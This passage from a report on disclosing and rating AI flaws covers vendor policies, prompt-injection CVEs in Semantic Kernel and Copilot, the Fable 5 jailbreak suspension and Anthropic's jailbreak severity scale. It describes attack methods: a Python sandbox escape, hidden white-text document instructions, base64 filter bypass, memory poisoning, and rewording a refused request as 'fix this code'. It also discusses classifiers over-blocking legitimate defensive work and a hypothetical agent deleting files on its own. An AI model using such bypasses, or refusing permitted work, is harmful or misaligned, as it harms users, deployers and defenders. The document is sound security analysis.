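Piao and colleagues measured how common these positions are. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's rules on reporting flaws. They posted a preprint in September 2025 and published the final paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

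The team found that 96 vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reports. Another 40% offered rewards, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying for them. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. The team then counted how often those vendors put each type of problem in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
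| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements made up by a model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 27% is easy to misquote because it is three of only the 11 vendors that addressed jailbreaks. One more acceptance would have raised it to 36%. Those three are about 1% of all 264 vendors, and most of the others had taken no position. Having no stated position does not always mean refusal. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched one in which a prompt injection led to code execution.

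The ordering is more informative than the exact percentages. Vendors accept problems they can describe as a breach of a familiar security goal. They also nearly always accept model extraction, which threatens their intellectual property. They are less willing to accept a problem when the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. This is an interpretation, and vendors give other reasons.

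Eight vendors said that the excluded problems had no demonstrable security impact, seven called them expected behaviour, five said they were hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch them. "Expected" can mean either predicted or intended, and a developer can predict that some prompts will get past a model's training without wanting any of them to. Difficulty in reproducing a problem is a better reason for doubt, but a researcher can address it by reporting a success rate.

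Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". That is true of the computer system, but if the session produces working malware, the victim may be a hospital that has never had a Google account. Qi and colleagues' distinction between a broken guardrail and its consequences helps someone handling a jailbreak report agree that no other user was harmed without implying that nobody could be harmed.

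Piao's team also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident data rely heavily on news reports, which cover offensive chatbots more than quietly repaired data leaks, so the true gap may be smaller.

The team collected policies up to August 2025, before Google and OpenAI opened their new programmes. It counted 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 vendors since 2018, so a researcher should read the current rules before testing.

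### Semantic Kernel and the hotel finder

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in the framework that its researchers had found and its developers had fixed. One of them, CVE-2026-26030, is a case where the term "vulnerability" fits.

The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city "Paris" to a search function. The framework then inserted the city's name into a short piece of Python code and ran the code to select matching hotels. An attacker who could influence the prompt could make the model pass a "city" that closed the quotation mark and continued with commands, which the framework would also run.

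Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this kind of attack, so they had written a blocklist of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where the code ran. The researchers got around both defenses by using names that weren't on the list. They started from a basic object that was still available and moved through Python's internal structure until they reached a function that runs system commands. One prompt was enough to open the calculator on the computer hosting the agent, which is the traditional harmless way to show that an attacker could run anything.

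Version 1.39.4 fixed the flaw, mainly by allowing only listed operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, instead of forbidding certain names. Customers can tell whether they are affected by checking their version number and whether they use the framework's in-memory store with its search filter. Those affected need to upgrade but don't need to rewrite their agents. Microsoft also tells them to look for signs that someone exploited the flaw before the upgrade, such as an agent unexpectedly starting a command line.

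The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, arose because a programmer had accidentally added a label that made a function available to the model. The function copied files out of a sealed environment, and an attacker could use it to place a program where Windows would run it at the next sign-in. Removing the label hid the function from the model.

Neither fix stops prompt injection. An attacker may still persuade the hotel finder to search for an absurd city, but the framework will no longer run the city's name as code. Microsoft's researchers conclude that the flaws were not bugs in the model and that a language model "is not a security boundary". The case is good evidence for NVIDIA's position, at least where a model's output goes into ordinary software. It is weaker evidence where the text itself is harmful, because there may be no later step at which to stop the harm.

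### The dispute over Copilot

In early 2026, the security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, and Microsoft declined to call any of them a vulnerability, according to the security company TecnetOne. Direct and indirect prompt injection could each reveal Copilot's system prompt. A user could upload a forbidden type of file by first converting it to plain text with base64, a standard encoding. A user could also run commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot does some of its work.

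Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave no access to anyone else's data. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so the behaviour could not be an unavoidable limitation of language models.

Russell's comparison is a fair reply to the claim that Microsoft could not have prevented this, but it doesn't answer Microsoft's main point, because a company can prevent many things that are not vulnerabilities. The four reports also differ in strength. An isolated environment is meant for running commands, so running them there would matter only if they could escape the environment or reach another customer. A system prompt is worth protecting only if it contains passwords or enforces access rules, which is also OWASP's position.

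The file upload is Russell's strongest example. If Microsoft bans certain file types for security reasons, the ban looks like an explicit security policy, and the encoding bypasses it. Under the CVE rules, a violation of security policy counts as a security impact. Whether this one should get a CVE number depends on what the ban protects. If it protects only the person uploading the file, bypassing it does little harm.

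Copilot also had problems that Microsoft did treat as security flaws. In an attack called Reprompt, after a victim clicked one link, the attacker could ask Copilot questions in the victim's name, such as which files the victim had opened that day. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft patched the flaw and that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were unaffected. The patch came about a week after Russell's disclosure, according to the website HackingPassion. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another attack in which a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a victim asked Copilot to summarize the page. Changing the victim's password did not remove the instructions.

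Microsoft therefore applied its bug bar fairly consistently. The technique was often prompt injection, and the decision depended on whether somebody else got hurt.

### When "fixed" means one wording

A Copilot flaw can have a clear victim and still lack a proper patch. On 6 March 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that a Word document could carry hidden instructions to Copilot. An employee who used the document as a source for a financial report might get a report with altered figures and a hidden copy of the instructions. When a colleague reused that report, the instructions could run again. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, explains that the instructions were in small white text on a white page, so the employee could not see them. Copilot could still read them because Word removes colour and font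 size before passing text to the model.

Måløy's timeline in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) shows that the attack still worked after each of Microsoft's two fixes. Microsoft released a new editing feature on 3 April. A test on 9 April showed that the original wording no longer worked, but a new prompt with a different task worked the same day. Microsoft tried again on 14 July by upgrading the underlying model to GPT-5.5, but the attack succeeded a day later with the newer GPT-5.6. When Måløy published on 28 July, withholding the exact prompts, no robust fix existed for this class of attack.

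On 9 April, a handler following the usual procedure could have repeated the reported steps, seen them fail and closed the case. That would have been reasonable for the hotel finder if someone had also checked that the new code allowed only harmless operations. Closing the Copilot case would have proved a mistake within hours, because the flaw did not depend on the wording.

Jailbreak reports carry the same danger. Testing many rewordings of the prompt before and after a fix partly addresses it. Suppose 40 of 50 variants worked before the fix and none of 50 new ones work afterwards. That is much better evidence than one failed prompt, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 6%, and it applies only to variants of the kind the tester wrote. An honest entry in the tracking system would record that the reported prompt no longer works, give the results for the variants, and leave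 the underlying problem open. Many tracking systems offer only "open" and "closed", which encourages people to mark a problem as fixed without enough evidence.

### Tendencies that cross no boundary

Judging a model's behavior by whether it is a vulnerability can also lead a team to dismiss a real problem. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to answer patients' messages, and a nurse notices that it tends to agree with whatever patients think is wrong with them. A man who thinks his chest pain is indigestion gets advice about indigestion. When the nurse reports this, the security team correctly replies that it is not a vulnerability, because there is no attacker and the assistant reads only the records it should.

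The clinic would be wrong to take that reply to mean that the assistant is working properly. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) uses the wider word "flaw" partly for this reason. Many reports of bias and untrustworthy behaviour don't match the accepted definition of a vulnerability. They also need a different kind of proof, because one bad answer does not establish a tendency. The nurse would have to collect several similar messages and show how often the assistant complies.

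Stretching "vulnerability" to include the nurse's finding would not help much. The security desk has no patch to request and no attacker to block, and its staff may know nothing about chest pain. Piao and colleagues recommend, more modestly, that vendors at least track such problems through a separate safety channel and monitor the trends. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty goes a little further for agents. It accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material, even if nobody tricked the agent into them. That would cover an agent that deletes a customer's files on its own initiative, but perhaps not an assistant that only gives bad advice.

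## How should the severity of a jailbreak be rated?

Someone has to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. A developer might change a filter the same night, wait for the next model, or do nothing. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic judged one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 so differently that the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

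### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend software.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way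 to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials gave only a brief explanation for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security authorities without describing the concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reconstructs the concern as a fear that the wrong people could trick a leading model into producing offensive cyber capabilities. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His post, reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, does not describe the original danger.

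Officials could have made a stronger public case for the order. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give that ability to anyone with an account. On 12 June the government knew of a bypass but may not have known how far it went, so stopping the model first and testing it afterwards was defensible. But a ban on foreigners was a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same prompt.

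Anthropic replied that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling a model for each one would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

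### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public account of the Amazon report is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the export control order. Anthropic had privately shared the Amazon report with Moussouris and asked for an opinion, so the review was expert but not independently commissioned.

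The Amazon researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code they had planted flaws in. They first requested a security review from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's older Opus model, and Fable 5 declined. The researchers then changed the request to "fix this code" and turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Software maintainers find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Security practitioners signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Moussouris says they had not read the paper, so their letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models but adds no information about the jailbreak.

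In its own comparison, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The demonstration of an exploit that Anthropic describes may well be the same thing as the patch-testing scripts that Moussouris describes. To check that a patch works, a tester usually triggers the flaw on the old version and confirms that the same steps fail on the new one. A script that does this lets people who have installed the patch test it, but it could also be a starting point for attacking those who haven't.

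The researchers already knew about every flaw in their test code, and other models could find those flaws too, so Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing special in these cases. The comparison does not show what "fix this code" would produce on software whose flaws the weaker models miss. Anthropic says only that the technique "did not expose" any capability unique to Mythos-class models, not that it could not.

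### What the safety margin blocks

Part of the confusion came from how Anthropic had set up Fable 5's classifiers, which it trains to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, moving stolen data out of a network, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
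| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocked requests in the last two rows make up the safety margin. Anthropic knows that most of them are harmless but blocks them anyway, because a classifier that stops only clearly dangerous requests will let some disguised dangerous ones through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

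Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the filter but reaches nothing dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, although claims of more serious ones had already circulated. For example, Resilient Cyber mentions the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards with lookalike characters and fictional stories. FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which gives Anthropic's view some outside support.

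Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier before the model returned, and says that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only that one technique. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, verified the figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

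### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic said developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

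A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is only sometimes right scores lower, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the good parts.
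- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker knows it. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public prompt gets the full score, as does one so obvious that it might as well be public. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

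Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include that the model found a serious new flaw in widely used software, that no fix is likely soon, or that the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a SQL injection example like those in common tutorials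 is rated CJS-0.

Adding the four scores gives a point for discoverability the same weight as a point for capability gain, although discoverability can change within hours if somebody posts the prompt. Keeping a jailbreak secret also lowers its score, so a developer that used the scale to set rewards would pay researchers less for keeping their jailbreaks secret. Secrecy is also weak protection if a second person can find the same prompt independently.

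In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that is also modeled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's first three axes, so the approach seems to have support beyond one company.

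### Log4Shell at two dates

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java applications use to write their logs. An attacker could send an application a short piece of text, for instance in the name field of a login form. When the library logged the text, it fetched a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The flaw became public in December 2021 and received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

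Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, with no other tool or model able to find the flaw. The jailbreak rates as severe because it gives an attacker a way, unknown to anyone else, into a large part of the internet. In a third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model into finding the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and rates CJS-0.

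The model's behaviour is the same at both dates, and only the other available tools have changed. Readers used to vulnerability scores may find this strange, because Log4Shell itself remained dangerous. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* reports that on 11 February 2024, more than two years after disclosure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) put the chance that attackers would exploit it within 30 days at about 98%, higher than for 99.998% of published CVEs. A company still running the old library should have treated it as an emergency, but a developer whose model could point out the flaw had no similar reason to hurry, because attackers already knew about it.

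### Scoring the Amazon report

The Amazon report can illustrate how the scale works, though the rating here is unofficial. If Anthropic's comparison is right, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Capability gain is then zero, which ends the scoring at CJS-0.

The zero for capability gain keeps the other three scores out of the total. Breadth is above 0 because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. The technique took a number of manual steps but no great skill at prompting, which suggests a middling score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability is high because "fix this code" is about as easy to discover as a prompt can be. If a sceptical official scored capability gain at even 1, all three scores would count towards the total, and the severity level might rise by much more than that one point suggests.

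To test the rating of zero, someone could take recent vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to find, give Fable 5 the affected code and ask it to fix the code. If Fable 5 fixed many of the vulnerabilities, asking for fixes would also be a way to find flaws that no other available model can find, which is one of the things Anthropic most wants to block. If Fable 5 did no better than the other two models, the government's fear would look misplaced.

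The exploit demonstration is also hard to classify. Under Anthropic's four categories, writing exploits is high-risk and Fable 5 should refuse it, but the same output scores zero on the severity scale because small models can produce it. The categories sort requests by type of activity, while the scale measures what the attacker gains. A developer could reasonably want both, but a government that had seen only the categories would have concluded that a serious safeguard had failed.

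With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which comparison to make first, and Anthropic could perhaps have made it in days instead of defending the model in general terms. But the scale might not have prevented the suspension, because it doesn't oblige any government to wait for the result.

### What CVSS, EPSS and SSVC were designed for

Security teams have two decades of experience with severity scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the organisation FIRST, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* sets out four groups of measurements. The Base group covers the flaw's lasting qualities, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. The Threat group covers qualities that change over time, the Environmental group covers one user's own systems, and the Supplemental group holds further information.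 The published score usually comes from the Base group, with the worst case assumed for the user's own circumstances.

CVSS measures impact as harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a strict scorer would give 0 both to a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write ransomware and to one that makes it write a rude poem.

The existing systems don't separate attacks well even when applied more loosely. Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, scored 56 published attacks on language models with CVSS and several other systems, and found that the scores varied little. They attributed this to scoring factors with fixed sets of answers that don't suit such attacks. However, the scores were averages of ratings by three language models, so the raters may account for some of the similarity.

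CVSS also has critics in its own field. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. That is a serious criticism of how organisations have used the score, but less so of the score itself, because a severe flaw is not necessarily likely to be exploited.

EPSS estimates the likelihood that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features of each CVE and data from companies that watch for attacks across the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, a team that follows EPSS can cover the same risk as one that follows CVSS with about an eighth of the work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build because only the developer sees what people type into its model, whereas sensors all over the internet record attempts to exploit a flaw in a web server.

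Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing how to respond to a flaw, such as fixing it at once or at the next scheduled update. A team answers a few questions in order, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much the affected system matters. In 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with this approach in BOD 26-04, a directive to federal agencies. Resilient Cyber welcomes the change but warns that the data needed to answer the questions is still incomplete.

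| System | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe a software flaw is | In the usual published score, whether anyone exploits it and what it would hit |
| EPSS | How likely attackers are to exploit a CVE within 30 days | How much damage they would do to a given organisation |
| SSVC | What to do about a flaw, and how soon | A number for ranking flaws that lead to the same action |
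| CJS | What a cyber jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing means | Where the model runs, and harms outside cybersecurity |

Anthropic's four axes don't include evidence that an attack is under way, which comes near the start of SSVC. Yet Anthropic relies on such evidence when describing its own response. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A scorer could use discretion to raise the level in such a case, but a decision tree that began with whether the jailbreak is in active use would be simpler and wouldn't depend on anyone remembering to do so.

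### Other scales for AI flaws

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026, covers data poisoning, model manipulation, and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. It uses some of SSVC's decision trees. The newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends AIVSS as the most natural place for a shared jailbreak scale, partly because its founding members come from rival companies and from government bodies such as NIST and CISA. The newsletter's writer is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the argument for shared ownership is sound.

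0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different score, from 0 to 10, used by a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks. The score rises with the number of models and vendors the jailbreak affects, the range of subjects it works on and the danger of the output. Suppose a prompt gets the same ordinary hacking advice out of ten companies' models. 0DIN would score the prompt higher because it works on ten models. Anthropic would rate it CJS-0 if an attacker could have got the advice elsewhere without a jailbreak. 0DIN's score is more useful to someone looking for weaknesses that the whole industry shares, and Anthropic's to a developer deciding whether a jailbreak needs an urgent response.

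### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber worries mainly that developers will grade their own failures. Before any severity scale existed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that developers listen to researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic, which had lost its newest product, ran the tests that measured zero capability gain. The rule against lowering a level offers little protection because the developer's own staff calculate the initial level.

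Software companies also rate their own vulnerabilities, and this mostly works because other people can check the ratings. The same could work for jailbreaks. Anyone who had the Amazon paper could try its prompts on GPT-5.5 and see whether Anthropic was right. Moussouris read the paper and provided some of this scrutiny, but few other outsiders had access. A developer that publishes a severity level could also publish the comparison behind it, or show it to a trusted third party if it is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. This helps, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting someone else's severity rating.

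Two teams could also rate the same 30 jailbreaks independently to check whether different people reach the same score. If one team often rated jailbreaks CJS-1 that the other rated CJS-3, the levels would be too vague to use in a contract or a law.

A second objection concerns where the model runs. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent with access to live company systems, yet Anthropic's scale rates both at the same level. This matters less than it seems for the misuse Anthropic has in mind, because a criminal who wants help writing ransomware can open their own account, and no customer's deployment is involved. But a company whose own agent might follow a hostile instruction needs to consider what that agent can access. It can start from the published level and add its own context, as CVSS intends with its Environmental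 group. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't, because most never did for CVSS.

The moving baseline is harder to defend. Suppose the best freely available tools can complete 10 of 100 difficult hacking tasks this year, and a jailbroken new model can complete 20. Next year the free tools can complete 60 and a jailbroken new model 70. Each jailbreak adds ten tasks, so the two might well get the same score, even though attackers can complete more than three times as many tasks with the second model. A minister who read only the scores would miss that increase.

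Careless developers can also lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in other companies' models. If a company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, that model's abilities become part of what is "widely available", and a jailbreak that would have been rated critical the week before may drop to low. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds little.

The reply is that the scale helps to decide how to respond to one jailbreak, so it should compare that jailbreak with other tools. Blocking a capability that attackers can get free elsewhere slows down only the customers who wanted it for honest work. For example, nobody would be safer today if models refused to discuss Log4Shell. This seems right, but it leaves the minister without a warning, so somebody also has to measure what attackers can do in total and publish that next to the severity levels. Recording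 the date and the comparison tools with every score would at least show a later reader why an old CJS-3 had become a CJS-0.

### What the filters cost defenders

Rating a jailbreak too high does harm, much of it to people who repair software. Anthropic admits that the classifier it built in response to the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so more of them go to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence.

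Such filters mostly stop honest people, because attackers send so few of the requests. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter catches every one of those but also blocks 1% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it stops 100 from attackers and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The filter may still be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could shut down a hospital. It is much harder to justify if the attacker can get the same answer by sending the request to another model, as Anthropic found in the Amazon case.

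Professional testers lose the most, because Fable 5 is supposed to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, even when the tester has a signed contract with the system's owner. Some approved organisations can use Mythos 5, but Moussouris expects most organisations never to qualify, including many that most need the help.

Defenders lose little when Opus 4.8 takes over on easy bugs like those in the Amazon report, because weaker models can do the same work. But the filter reacts to what a request looks like and can't determine in advance how hard the bug is. A hospital's programmer repairing a difficult flaw may get the weaker model when the stronger one would have made a difference. The same block would stop an attacker looking for that flaw, so the case for the filter is also strongest for difficult flaws.

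Moussouris draws on earlier attempts to restrict security tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its controls in terms so broad that they also covered sharing information about vulnerabilities. Moussouris helped negotiate exemptions, which took years. In the 1990s, US controls on strong encryption led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption, which attackers then broke. These cases show that controls on tools used for both attack and defense can hurt defenders. They are weaker evidence about whether a filter on a hosted model slows attackers, because a developer can adjust the filter in a day and monitor who triggers it.

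Anthropic has already made one such adjustment, to Fable 5's biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Moussouris had earlier mocked a filter so sensitive that a question about bee flatulence could set it off. The cyber filter may not be as safe to loosen, because harmless and dangerous questions in biology are often about different things, while "fix this code" is the same request whoever sends it.

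## Who should be told about a flaw in a model, and when may it be published?

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell before anyone can rate it. Researchers and vendors settled this question for ordinary software after decades of argument. Machine learning researchers instead follow the habits of academic publishing, and neither approach fits language models well.

### How coordinated disclosure works

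Suppose a student discovers that a hospital's booking software shows her other patients' appointments. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports this privately to the company that makes the software. Both sides keep the flaw secret while the company confirms it and writes a fix, a period called the embargo. The company then releases the fix with an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and what customers should do. After that, the student can publish her own account. Security firms work in much the same way. Under NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the firm's researchers draft an advisory and discuss it with the vendor.

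The embargo protects customers, who can often do little until a fix exists, while an attacker could use the details at once. It usually lasts a few months at most, so that the company cannot bury the report. If the company does nothing, the student may publish anyway.

When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can help. Since 1988, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University has taken in reports, arranged fixes with vendors and published advisories. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The response was an early large case of coordination across vendors, and the first by Moussouris's count. Many vendors released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky hoped to keep the details secret for another month, but they leaked after 13 days.

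Researchers also need protection from the vendor, because testing somebody's system can look like breaking into it. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. NCSC Ireland's *NCSC CVD Policy* contains one for people who report flaws in the agency's own systems. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026, a fairly typical company version, bars researchers from keeping data they come across, going further than they need to prove the flaw, or demanding payment as a condition of reporting it. In return, Anthropic promises not to sue and to acknowledge reports within three business days.

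The policy still leaves Anthropic with a lot of power. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and researchers may not reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing that they can. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so somebody who tests the same jailbreak on five companies' models needs one from each.

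### How machine learning researchers publish

Machine learning researchers usually announce a result in a preprint, a paper that has not yet gone through peer review. They get credit for being first, and their colleagues expect enough detail to repeat the experiment, so a paper about jailbreaks often includes working prompts. Some teams warn developers beforehand, but the field has no standard waiting period between the warning and publication. In 2023, Zou and others described an automated way to find strings of characters that made models answer harmful requests. They found the strings using open models, and some worked on several companies' commercial chatbots. The team told the companies before publishing, and released its code.

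This openness has helped defenders too. Nasr and colleagues could break 12 defences partly because their inventors had described them in public, and FAR.AI built most of its test attacks from public techniques. If researchers had kept this work private, developers would have had less to test against and buyers would have known less about which defences fail.

Many jailbreaks never appear in a paper. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that people post many of them on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly", and attribute this partly to reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find.

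### What goes wrong with models

The student with the booking software has one company to write to. Someone with a jailbreak that works on many models may have a dozen, plus the companies that have built products on those models, often without saying so. Telling them all is risky while the jailbreak still works. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 12 would be

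1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

The 2% figure is invented, but the risk of a leak does grow with every recipient. Telling only one developer makes a leak less likely, but it leaves the other developers' safeguards vulnerable to anyone who finds the same jailbreak.

It is also hard to know when to end the embargo. A fix may block only the reported wording, as happened with the Word document attack on Copilot, so an embargo that ends when the reported prompt stops working may end while variants still work. Waiting until nobody can find a variant could delay publication indefinitely.

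Flaws in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are even harder to handle. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro will keep working on every existing copy, whatever DeepSeek releases next. An embargo could give companies that host the model time to add filters, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who runs the model at home and can ignore any update.

Publishing a flaw can also do harm after it has been fixed. Once a hospital has updated its booking software, the student's instructions for the attack no longer work there. But a published jailbreak may still help someone find a variant that works, and if the paper includes the model's instructions for making a nerve agent, no change to the model makes those instructions safe. A researcher can reduce the danger by announcing that the jailbreak exists, describing the method in general terms and leaving out the prompts and answers. Academics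 dislike this practice because other researchers then cannot check the claim.

### The British proposal

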